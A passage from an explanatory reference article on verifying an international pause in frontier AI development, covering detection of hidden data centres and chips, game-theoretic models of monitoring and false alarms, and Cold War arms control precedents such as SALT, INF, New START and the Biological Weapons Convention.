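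The result depends on comparing against a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When the recording was faulty, the detector sometimes missed the hidden training and gave inspectors no sign that anything was wrong. The test also produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Gan assumes that every finding is true, so a system that produced many false findings would deter less than the model suggests.

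### Hidden data centres

A state that wanted to cheat would choose the method least likely to be detected, so excellent monitoring at declared sites mainly pushes cheating elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that the search for hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls.

They measure facilities in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. If nobody is trying to hide them, facilities of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more can mostly be detected, chiefly by satellite. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, and smaller sites are much harder to detect. If a state is hiding a site, they think even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although the largest would be difficult to hide. The 10,000 figure rests on a single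 analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Inspectors can also check compliance by counting chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is a large gap at the start of an agreement, but it need not grow. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI processors, three firms make the specialised memory they need, and one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few suppliers, inspectors could track new chips from the factory. If they did this well, they would have to search for hidden stocks only once.

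A smaller hidden project would also take longer to catch up. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a project with a hundredth of the follower's usual compute would do its own research a tenth as fast. By this reference's calculation, Gan's simplest catch-up formula gives such a project about 28 months to reach the leader's level, compared with 12 months for the full programme. Monitors would have more than twice as long to find the project, though it would be much harder to detect. The calculation leaves out growth in compute, which would shorten the time. It also assumes that a tiny project could absorb the leader's methods as fast as a large one, which is unlikely.

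### Research that needs few chips

Better methods can substitute for chips, and a state can develop many such methods without a large data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports that about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, required fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no reliable way to find all clusters of that size and calls them effectively undetectable.

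This partly supports the sceptics who argue that a breakthrough in methods could defeat limits on hardware. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important improvements show their full value only at scale. A state that wanted to turn secret research into a frontier system would therefore eventually need many more chips, which would make the project easier to detect. Inspectors could also check the training code at declared sites for undisclosed methods. That would stop a state from exploiting a secretly developed idea in its largest data centres, but not in a hidden data centre.

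A secret programme can also be exposed through the people who work on it. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers are able to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to watch and interview. Of 28 possible ways to verify limits on research, Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against covert projects.

Those methods will weaken as AI takes over AI research. A secret project today needs both experts and chips, but one run by capable AI systems would need only chips, and the software would be much easier to copy and hide than scientists are. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research by the time any agreement takes effect. A pause that began before AI was doing that much of the research would be easier to verify. After that, secret data centres, which Scher already considers the hardest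 problem, would matter even more.

### What is ready to use

Scher and Thiergart (2024) found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research before anyone could use them. They were still fairly optimistic, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can enter a data centre, count the chips and install cameras do not need chips that report their own location.

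| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Whether declared chips stay where they should | Usable now, if states grant access |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Whether a secret project exists | Usable now, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| Power meters and network monitors outside the chips | Whether declared chips are training new models | Early tests; Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round them without much more research |
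| Meters built into the chips | How much computation each chip has done | No working prototypes |

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods and found that the most useful for treaties were the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is far longer than any pause in Gan's examples could last. Ansari also warns that chip production may become less concentrated over a similar period, which would make these methods harder to impose. Koopmanschap and Barten think production is unlikely to become less concentrated in the next few years.

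A pause that began soon would therefore have to rely mainly on inspectors and informants, with power meters as a promising addition. Several weak methods could be enough when combined. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification that they consider largely independent: security features in chips, network monitors, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If all six were in place and fully independent, and each had a 9 per cent chance of exposing a secret project within the response window, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 43 per cent, just above the level at which pausing becomes risk-dominant. With only the three layers that rely on people, each would need about a 17 per cent chance. In practice the layers would overlap, because a project small enough to escape satellites also employs fewer people who might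 report it, so each layer would need a somewhat higher chance than these figures.

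## Does it matter who sees the evidence of cheating?

When a state responds to signs of a secret advance, its response may restore the pause or end it. The outcome depends on whether the other state understands what provoked the response, which in turn depends on who has seen the evidence. Monitoring is public when all parties see the same evidence of compliance, such as readings that a power meter sends to both governments. It is private when each party sees only its own evidence, such as images from its spy satellites.

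### How repeated play supports restraint

In the running example, each state chooses once, but in a real pause governments would decide every month whether to keep complying. A state that cheats this month risks losing its rival's restraint in every later month.

Mailath and Morris (2005), in *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*, use a simple game to study this. Each month, both players get 2 if both hold back and 0 if neither does. A player that cheats alone gets 3 and leaves the other with −1. Any single month is a prisoner's dilemma. But suppose both players hold back until the first alarm and never again after it, a rule that game theorists call the "grim trigger". Let δ be the value a state gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. Let p be the chance of a month without an alarm when both comply, and q the chance when one cheats. Mutual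 restraint is an equilibrium if:

δ > 1 / (3p − 2q)

Suppose monitoring raises an alarm in 2 per cent of months without cheating and 20 per cent of months with it. Then p is 0.98 and q is 0.80, so δ must exceed 75 per cent. (This reference calculated this figure and those derived below, unless otherwise stated.) A government that cares about next month almost as much as this one would therefore comply, even though a month of cheating usually goes unnoticed. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that the Folk Theorem, the general result behind this example, always holds in two-player games.

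The example assumes that a month of cheating gains a state only 1, but sceptics of a pause expect a secret advance in AI to be decisive. The rule also works only if both states apply it to the same alarms.

### Alarms that both sides see

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose firms agree to limit production to keep prices high. Firms can't see how much the others produce, but they all see the market price, which falls if one of them cheats or if demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below an agreed trigger, the firms start a price war, and they go back to limiting production after a fixed period. No firm cheats in equilibrium, so each can work out that weak demand caused the price war. They still have to go through with it, because cheating would be profitable if they did not punish low prices.

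Since the price is public, every firm knows when the price war begins and ends, and no firm mistakes it for a new betrayal. Two governments that received the same meter readings would likewise each know when the other was entitled to respond, and would expect the response to stop where the agreement said it should.

Public evidence is more useful still if it identifies the culprit. In 1994, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that patient players can sustain cooperation when public evidence is informative enough, which includes distinguishing one player's cheating from another's. A low price in Green and Porter's market doesn't show which firm cheated, so all the firms suffer. An alarm from a data centre in China or the United States usually points to a suspect. Governments could then penalise that suspect, for example through extra inspections, without giving up the pause.

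### What false alarms cost

Suppose a shared monitoring system raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of months, independently each month. The chance of no false alarm in 36 months is 0.98³⁶, or 48 per cent. If the first alarm ended the pause, there would be a 52 per cent chance of it ending within 36 months even if nobody cheated. If each government had its own independent system with the same error rate, and an alarm from either ended the pause, that chance would be 77 per cent.

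The table compares this rule with two more patient ones. It assumes that a state that cheats continuously sets off an alarm in 20 per cent of months. In the last row, inspectors visit after every alarm, dismiss nine in ten false alarms and confirm eight in ten real ones.

| What ends the pause | Chance that it ends within 36 months if nobody cheats | Chance that it ends within 12 months if one state cheats |
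|---|---|---|
| The first alarm | 52% | 93% |
| Two alarms within three months | 3% | 47% |
| An alarm that inspectors confirm | 7% | 88% |

Waiting for a second alarm almost eliminates the risk of ending a pause by mistake, but it gives a cheat more time. With a 12-month response window, this rule has a 47 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time (second row), just above the 42 per cent at which pausing becomes risk-dominant in the running example. A year into Gan's pause, the window has shrunk to 8.6 months and the chance falls to about a third, which is barely enough to deter cheating. Inspections do better if the inspectors arrive quickly, because they bring in new evidence.

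Governments could also copy the cartel and race for a limited period after each alarm. If they raced for three months and then paused again, the pause would still be in force 94 per cent of the time despite false alarms. But this approach suits AI badly, because states would keep whatever capabilities they gained in those three months, whereas firms can return to their old prices after a price war. Each round of racing would also risk catastrophe.

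Mild penalties also face a theoretical objection. *Optimal Cartel Equilibria with Imperfect Monitoring*, a 1986 paper by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, examined which penalties work best for a cartel like Green and Porter's. In a passage quoted in the 2010 blog post *green porter model and aps1986*, Pearce explains that punishing a wider range of outcomes less severely is generally inefficient, because a wider range separates good behaviour from bad less well. On this view, governments should save a severe penalty for the most incriminating evidence.

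A graduated response can meet the objection if its early steps gather evidence and only the last one punishes. The first alarm might lead to questions, an unexplained alarm to an inspection, and a refused inspection to a halt to all work at the site. The states would resume development only after a confirmed breach.

Governments could also make cheating less tempting by agreeing to looser limits. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies*, Porter (1981) found that a cartel facing uncertain demand generally does best by producing more than the amount that would maximise its joint profits. By analogy, a pause with noisy monitoring might last longer if it allowed slow, declared progress than if it banned all progress, though any permitted progress adds to the danger the pause is meant to limit.

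### When each side has its own evidence

Under private monitoring, where each state sees only its own evidence, a state with a suspicious reading does not know whether its rival expects a response. Suppose an American satellite detects unexplained heat at a Chinese site that is complying with the pause. If Washington restarts development, Beijing, which has seen no alarm, will see this as an unprovoked breach. If Washington does nothing, it ignores the kind of evidence its threats depend on.

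Even tiny differences in the evidence each side sees can cause problems. Mailath and Morris study "almost-public" monitoring, in which each player gets its own reading but the readings nearly always agree, as they might if two teams of analysts interpreted the same meter data. In these games, the grim trigger fails if alarms are more likely when both players cheat than when only one does, which is what we would expect of most monitoring systems.

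Suppose Washington's analysts report an alarm in the first month and Washington resumes development, 99 per cent sure that Beijing's analysts reported the same alarm and that Beijing has resumed too. Washington then gets one clean reading after another. If 80 per cent of months are clean when one state races and 64 per cent when both do, each clean reading multiplies the odds that Beijing is still pausing by 1.25. After 21 in a row, Washington thinks Beijing is more likely to be pausing than racing. If the clean readings continue, Washington will eventually prefer to pause again, so it would not carry out a threat to race forever. Such a long run would be extremely unlikely if both states were racing, so this flaw is mainly theoretical.

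In the second, more worrying example, the pause ends at the second alarm, however long ago the first one was. Mailath and Morris find that this rule is never an equilibrium when monitoring is almost public, even though it seems more forgiving. If Washington gets its first alarm after many months without one, Beijing almost certainly gets that alarm too. Under the rule, Washington should keep pausing. But if Beijing's analysts reported an alarm in any earlier month, this is Beijing's second, and Beijing is about to end its pause.

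Suppose Beijing's analysts report an alarm in 1 per cent of the months that Washington's analysts call clean. If Beijing was still pausing before the latest alarm, then after 30 clean months Washington can be only 77 per cent sure that Beijing will keep pausing. That is below the threshold in the version of the running example that requires 79 per cent confidence, so in that version Washington should resume at its own first alarm. After 100 clean months, Washington's confidence falls to 50 per cent, because each month is another chance for the two records to diverge without either government knowing.

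### Rules that ignore old alarms

In both examples, an old difference between the two records can affect behaviour forever. Mailath and Morris proved in 2002 that equilibria can survive small differences in evidence if they have "bounded recall", meaning that players need only the last L readings, for some number L, to decide what to do. Each player must also strictly prefer to follow the rule.

The reason is that two short records are more likely to match than two long ones. If the two governments' readings differ in 1 per cent of months, their records of the last three months match 97 per cent of the time, but their records of the last 36 months match only 70 per cent. In almost-public monitoring, a government that gets a particular reading can be nearly certain that the other got it too. Mailath and Morris point out that this makes each shared reading a p-evident event, the kind of almost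 public event that common p-belief depends on.

They also find that other rules, under which early readings can matter indefinitely, generally fail if private evidence is varied enough, however close the monitoring is to being public. One reason is that intelligence contains details the rule ignores. For example, two readings might both count as clean, although one is more typical of a rival that is still pausing. A state that collects enough of the more typical readings may come to doubt that its rival is responding to an earlier alarm.

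Limiting the players' memory doesn't necessarily rule out much cooperation. In *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, Mailath and Olszewski (2008) prove that a version of the Folk Theorem still holds. Their proof replaces a flawed one in the 2002 paper.

For a pause, this suggests that governments should disregard a false alarm after a few months. A confirmed secret advance should count for longer, because the state that cheated keeps the capability. If governments ignored everything older than three months, a state could build up an advantage through small breaches spaced far enough apart. The governments would therefore need to keep one shared record of confirmed breaches, so that acting on old breaches did not depend on two private records matching.

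### Telling each other what the monitors found

Governments can create a shared record by announcing their private readings. Fudenberg and Levine (2002) explain in *The Nash Threats Folk Theorem With Communication and Approximate Common Knowledge* that players' beliefs about the past "gradually drift apart" under private monitoring. Truthful messages reverse this by giving both players the same history to act on, even if nobody can check the messages directly.

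Kandori and Matsushima (1998), in *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, used secret price cutting as their main example. A firm cannot see its rivals' discounts, but an unexplained fall in its own sales is a clue. They constructed equilibria in which firms voluntarily report such clues and cooperate as a result. Olivier Compte published a similar result the same year.

With two players, both results rely on players reporting only once every several periods. According to Fudenberg and Levine, Matsushima showed in 1991 that when two players' evidence is independent, truthful reports in every period always waste some of the possible gains from cooperation. Collecting evidence over several periods makes each report more accurate. With the alarm rates used above, a government that complained only after at least two alarms in 12 months would accuse a compliant rival in 2 per cent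 of years and a cheating rival in 73 per cent. But a year is as long as the response window at the start of Gan's pause, so the report might arrive too late for the government to respond.

Getting states to report evidence honestly is the harder problem. McLean, Obara and Postlewaite (2005), in *Informational Smallness and Private Monitoring in Repeated Games*, note that players will not want to reveal information that could trigger a punishment for everyone. Suppose Washington finds suspicious evidence, and announcing it would end the pause. In the running example, both states would then race and get 1.0 each. If Washington stays silent and keeps pausing, it gets 2.5 if the alarm was false and 0.6 if Beijing is cheating and nobody stops it. Washington therefore does better by staying silent unless it is more than 79 per cent sure that Beijing is cheating. If Beijing can predict this, good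 American satellites will deter it much less than their accuracy would suggest. Washington would have far less reason to stay silent if an announcement led only to an inspection.

A government that wanted to escape the pause would have the opposite incentive, to invent an alarm.

Fudenberg and Levine deal with false reports by comparing them. Both players announce what they saw, and if the announcements differ, there is a chance that cooperation ends. Suppose each government's reading matches the other's with probability c, and the other reports honestly. Lying raises the chance of a mismatch from 1 − c to c, so the expected penalty for a mismatch, F, deters lying if:

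(2c − 1) × F > gain from lying

If the readings match 90 per cent of the time, the penalty has to be only 1.25 times the gain. At 60 per cent it has to be five times the gain, and at 50 per cent no penalty is enough. Cross-checking can therefore work for two teams reading the same meter, but not for two spy agencies with unrelated sources. Even when it works, honest governments would sometimes disagree and incur the penalty. Fudenberg and Levine show that simpler messages can make this happen less often, because two governments are more likely to agree on "concern" or "no concern" than on a detailed assessment. The messages still have to be detailed enough to distinguish compliance from cheating.

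A third observer makes lying easier to expose, because its report can help show which of two conflicting reports is false. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (2019) also uses cross-checked messages, so players monitor each other by what they "hear" as well as what they "see". McLean and colleagues add that a player has little to gain from lying if its report is unlikely to change the combined verdict, a condition that is harder to meet with only two players. A pause is harder to sustain with more parties, but neutral states or a joint inspection body could supply extra reports without being parties to it.

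### Why intelligence services withhold what they find

Even an honest government may have good reasons not to share its evidence. If it publishes an intercepted message, its rival will learn which channel to close, and revealing something that only ten people knew may expose the informant. This matters for AI because Scher expects such sources to be the best way to uncover secret research.

Disclosure can also weaken the pause. Suppose Washington has a 50 per cent chance of detecting a secret advance in time, but would lose a source by proving an accusation today, which would reduce its chance of detecting the next advance to 35 per cent. If both sides' detection chances fell that far, the confidence required to keep the pause would rise from 33 to 79 per cent. An agency that withholds evidence may therefore be protecting the agreement as well as its methods.

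Secrecy also has drawbacks. A government that never shows any evidence gives its rival little reason to fear detection. If it makes accusations without proof, its rival and other countries cannot easily tell whether they are pretexts for leaving the pause.

Keeping good news secret can be just as damaging. In the earlier example of Beijing's spies, the pause collapsed because Washington could not tell when the spies had learned that its satellites had seen nothing suspicious. If Beijing proved each success by showing Washington what the spies had obtained, the pause would hold in the 30 per cent of cases in which they succeeded, but the proof would also help Washington catch them.

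A state could use inspections to turn a secret tip into public evidence without revealing the tip. A treaty could let each state request a fixed number of inspections a year without giving reasons. If Washington requested ten and based only one on a tip, Beijing could not easily tell which, and both governments would see what the inspectors found. The quota would have to be large enough to hide the tips, but small enough that neither state feared inspectors would steal its technology.

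### When faster news makes a pause harder

States also need evidence that their rival has stopped. In the version of *Racing to Ruin* with slow news, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a company learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The news is always true, but a company that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival has stopped.

In the main numerical example, racing leads to disaster after one unit of time on average. If both companies are known to be rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 units to arrive on average. With faster news, they stop in every equilibrium. Each would still rather stop second, because it would gain a small lead, so they may hold out for a while. A shorter delay makes that lead smaller and gives them less reason to hold out. The numbers are illustrative, and the example is unusually favourable to restraint because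 disaster is so likely.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that the other is a "crazy" type that never stops, whatever it learns. The table applies their formulas to the same example, with an average delay of two units.

| Belief that the rival is rational | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Both race until disaster in every equilibrium |
| 9% to 17% | Rational companies may stop immediately or race forever |
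| Above 17% | The chance that two rational companies race forever has an upper limit, which falls as trust rises |

That limit is about 4 per cent at 50 per cent trust. The same distrust does far more harm when trust is low, because even two rational companies then race to disaster.

Two decisions explain the thresholds. A company that stops first is betting that its rival is rational and will soon learn of the stop. Faster news makes this bet safer. But when two companies plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to continue until it has proof that the other has stopped, and faster news reduces what it loses by waiting.

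Greater transparency can therefore backfire. If each company is 8 per cent sure that its rival is rational, a joint stop is possible when news takes between 2.3 and 4 units of time to arrive, but every equilibrium ends in disaster when it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news takes less than 0.56 units. In this example, transparency backfires only when that confidence is between about 7 and 12 per cent. A government that was more confident in its rival would have little reason to fear faster monitoring.

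In the model, stopping is permanent, but a real government can leave a pause. Fudenberg and Koh note that the threat to resume could persuade rivals to stop earlier, but that similar threats could also keep a race going longer than it otherwise would. They leave reversible stopping to future work.

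## Have rivals kept arms limits without certainty about each other?

In theory, patchy evidence, false alarms and disputes over what counts as cheating can each end a pause. The United States and the Soviet Union faced all three during the Cold War and still kept several arms limits for years. The table lists the main agreements, and one that many countries joined and the Soviet Union secretly broke.

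| Agreement | In force | What it limited | How the parties checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–77 | Launchers for long-range nuclear missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972–2002 | Defences against those missiles | Satellites and other intelligence |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | All biological weapons | No agreed system |
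| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | Land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Satellites, data exchanges, and inspections until 2001 |
| START | 1994–2009 | Long-range missiles, bombers and warheads | Satellites, data exchanges and inspections |
| New START | 2011–26 | The same, at lower levels | Satellites, inspections until 2020, data exchanges until 2023 |

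### SALT and its private forum

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced their first two agreements in May 1972. Neither allowed inspections. Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to monitor the other, and both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide weapons from it. The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count them more easily than missiles.

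Satellite pictures still left doubts, so the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission, which met privately in Geneva and let each side ask about anything suspicious. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) includes a State Department account of eight American questions and six Soviet ones. The table shows four of them.

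| Who asked | What it had seen | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| United States | New silos of an unfamiliar design (1973) | Moscow said they were launch-control posts. Washington came to agree and closed the question in 1977. |
| United States | An air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking ballistic missiles (1973–74) | Moscow denied any breach, but the activity soon stopped. |
| United States | Old launchers that Moscow would not dismantle on time (1976) | Moscow admitted that 41 were late before Washington could complain, and finished the work by an agreed date. |
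| Soviet Union | Large shelters over American missile silos (from 1973) | Washington said they kept out the weather. It cut their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979. |

Neither government became certain about the other. Washington closed the question about the silos but said it would keep watching for activity that might reopen it. But each government learned what the other had seen and what would satisfy it, so the two came to share some evidence that had been private. Sidney Graybeal, a former US commissioner, told the senators that the commission had discussed the radar without exposing intelligence sources.

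One dispute arose because the Interim Agreement barred converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for "heavy" ones but did not define "heavy". On the last day of talks, the Americans announced their own definition, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, a missile much bigger than their older light ones. The Americans objected but conceded that this was not a violation. Better satellites could not have settled the dispute. The SALT II treaty, signed in 1979, defined the term.

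There were also false alarms. In 1975 the United States investigated signs that Soviet lasers might be blinding its satellites, and American newspapers later reported this as a violation. Analysts traced the signs to large fires along broken gas pipelines. If the rule had been to end the agreement at the first alarm, an industrial accident would have ended it.

The commission could not publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed. Graybeal argued that this rule let the two sides clear up ambiguous activity before outsiders declared a violation. The rule kept the proceedings only from outsiders, so it did not make the monitoring private in the game-theoretic sense. The same practice continued under the INF Treaty. In 2012, a State Department spokesman told the research blog Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2012) that the parties still exchanged notifications but would not release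 them.

Graybeal and his successor had reason to present the commission's record favourably, because they had run its American side and were testifying while the government was trying to get SALT II through the Senate. The commission also depended on governments wanting to use it. Everard finds in *Arms Control Discourse* that the Reagan administration played down the commission's role between 1981 and 1985, while public accusations of Soviet cheating made useful discussion harder.

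### What "effective" verification meant

Satellites alone could not verify the INF Treaty because the missiles it covered travelled on mobile launchers, which could move at night. The treaty allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, and later 10. Each could also keep up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001), the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846.

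In the first 90 days, American teams carried out 115 inspections covering 133 sites, and Soviet teams inspected 31. Over 13 years the United States conducted 540 inspections and the other parties 311, according to the American ambassador's speech in International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). (The State Department's sheet credits the United States with 851, which is the sum of the two figures.)

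All this access still could not prove that the Soviet Union had hidden nothing. Paul Nitze, a senior American arms control adviser, told the Senate that "no verification regime could provide such assurance," according to *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*. He argued for the treaty on the grounds that a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and that the Soviets would trust it less every year without flight tests. According to the Los Angeles Times (1988), former CIA director William Colby conceded that Moscow could hide "a single weapon, or several weapons" but said it could not hide an effective force.

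American officials called this standard "effective verification". In *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for Congress, Woolf (2011) writes that a treaty meets the standard if the United States is confident of detecting "militarily significant violations in time to respond". The detection chance in the running example rests on the same idea, though the officials never attached a probability to the standard. Woolf describes the final verdict on compliance as essentially political, because treaty language can be unclear and intelligence always leaves some uncertainty.

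The standard was achievable because it covered only "significant" violations. Each side had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. An AI pause could use the same standard only if small violations were equally harmless. A small stock of extra chips might be harmless, but one copied file containing a much more capable model might not be.

INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile, Russia made accusations of its own, and a meeting of the treaty's commission made no progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The United States withdrew in 2019. The timing suggests that continued inspections might have prevented the breach but does not prove it, because inspections covered only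 declared sites and a state can develop a new missile elsewhere.

START brought similar inspections to long-range weapons. By the time it expired in 2009, both arsenals were well below its limits, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation. This is a good record of compliance, but cutting so far below the limits also suggests that neither country much wanted the weapons it gave up.

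### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. A radar deep inside could help run a nationwide missile defence. Around 1979 the Soviet Union began building one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 465 miles from the nearest border and looking out over 2,500 miles of Soviet territory, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). American intelligence found it in 1983. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space.

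Both governments could see the radar, so they disputed its purpose. Documents published in *The Glasnost Tours* (Hoffman, 2010) show that each government's private view was more accurate than its public one. In June 1986, a CIA report that stayed secret until 2000 concluded that the radar would fill a gap in Soviet early warning, and that the builders had chosen the wrong place because it saved money and was near transport. That December, Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official, wrote in an internal memo that the radar broke the treaty.

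In September 1987 the Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov arranged for members of the US Congress to visit the site, where their party took more than 1,000 photographs. A month later Mikhail Gorbachev offered to halt construction for a year, but the United States insisted on demolition. Soviet ministers still hoped to get something in return, and the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, did not publicly admit the violation until October 1989.

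The United States stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute over the Soviet radar, and signed the INF Treaty before the dispute was settled. In 1988 it took a tougher position, calling new nuclear agreements "impossible" until the radar was gone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. Officials also debated whether to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to leave the ABM Treaty. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988, Volume XLIV, Part 1*, prints the arguments against doing so, including that four years had passed since the discovery and that the Soviets seemed to have stopped work.

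Sceptics of arms control see such patience as weakness. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that Washington "typically is loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations because it wants to protect the negotiations. The Krasnoyarsk case partly supports this, since Washington stayed in the treaty, but it also complained loudly for years. It could wait safely because the radar was unfinished and would have been of limited use without a large system of interceptors, which satellites could also have seen. A government that suspected a secret AI project of nearing a decisive advance would not have the same assurance that waiting was safe.

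### New START without inspectors

New START's parties began with much better information. Each carried out 18 inspections in 2011, the maximum allowed, and by 2012 they had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications about their forces, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. That exchange broke down in stages:

- In 2020 both countries suspended inspections because of COVID-19.
- In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and the United States declared it non-compliant.
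- In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sharing data, but promised to respect the limits. Washington later withheld its own data in response.
- On 5 February 2026 the treaty expired.

TASS, the Russian state news agency, reports that in June 2023 the two governments agreed to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises.

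Washington knew less about Russia's arsenal after it lost its inspectors, because satellite images show silos but not how many warheads each missile carries. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that in January 2025 the State Department could say only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and "may have exceeded" it by a small number.

As far as anyone outside Russia can tell, the limits therefore roughly held for three years with little more than a promise and national intelligence to support them. Possible reasons include the cost of a new build-up and the size of both arsenals, which made a small excess unimportant. Neither reason would necessarily apply to AI. The restraint also did not lead to a new agreement. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter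 that this "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says "the final straw" before the suspension was New START's requirement that Russia report where its heavy bombers were. By late 2022 Ukraine was attacking Russian airbases, apparently with the help of American intelligence. Moscow also gave broader political reasons, including American support for Ukraine, so the reporting requirement may be partly an excuse. Still, reports that had reassured both sides in peacetime could plausibly have helped an enemy choose targets once one side was at war.

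### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it set up no inspectorate and no exchange of verified data. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union began to expand its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The American government suspected the true cause, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not disprove this at the time. Western governments grasped the scale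 of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, and did not restart its programme when it later suspected the Soviets. President Nixon's advisers thought the weapons added little to a country with nuclear ones. In the earlier models' terms, abstaining was the better choice for Washington whatever Moscow did. Few people think either government sees pausing frontier AI that way.

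American restraint did not reassure the Soviets either. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were just hiding their programme better. Alibek helped run an illegal programme, so his memoir is not neutral evidence, but it fits the theory. The United States had really stopped, at some sacrifice, and its rival had no way to confirm that it had.

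The convention is still in force, which shows that a treaty's survival is weak evidence of compliance. Of these cases, it is also the most similar to AI as sceptics describe it, where the forbidden work looks like legitimate research and fits inside ordinary buildings.

### Why arms control is rare

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why states usually do not agree to more verification, even when the lack of it is damaging. Monitoring that reveals whether a state is arming also tends to reveal other things, such as where its forces are weak. The access that would reassure one side may therefore endanger the other.

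They model one state that might arm and another that monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret arming succeeds, and τ the chance that the monitoring state detects a failed attempt in that period. Let S be what the two states save between them by avoiding an arms race or war, and let Δ be what the arming state gains from success, compared with its position after being caught. If arming costs nothing, a deal can deter cheating when:

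[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × Δ

The left side is the largest reward available for compliance, multiplied by the chance that a cheat loses it, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. A cheat can lose the reward by getting caught or by succeeding, since success soon becomes obvious. Faster weapons programmes need closer monitoring because secret arming is more likely to succeed. If Δ stays at five times S, by this reference's own arithmetic, the detection chance must be at least 21 per cent when secret arming has a 5 per cent chance of success, 44 per cent when it has a 10 per cent chance and 71 per cent when it has a 15 per cent chance.

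Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. The security requirement sets a maximum, because access must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use the information to attack or arm itself than keep the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

The model also implies that if monitoring revealed whether a state was complying and nothing else, some deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat. With such monitoring, a state that faced a sudden breakout would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This counts against the argument that the prize from superintelligence is too large for any pause to survive. But the model assumes that enough access can expose any cheating, which is doubtful for research that needs only a handful of chips.

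Their evidence comes from three periods:

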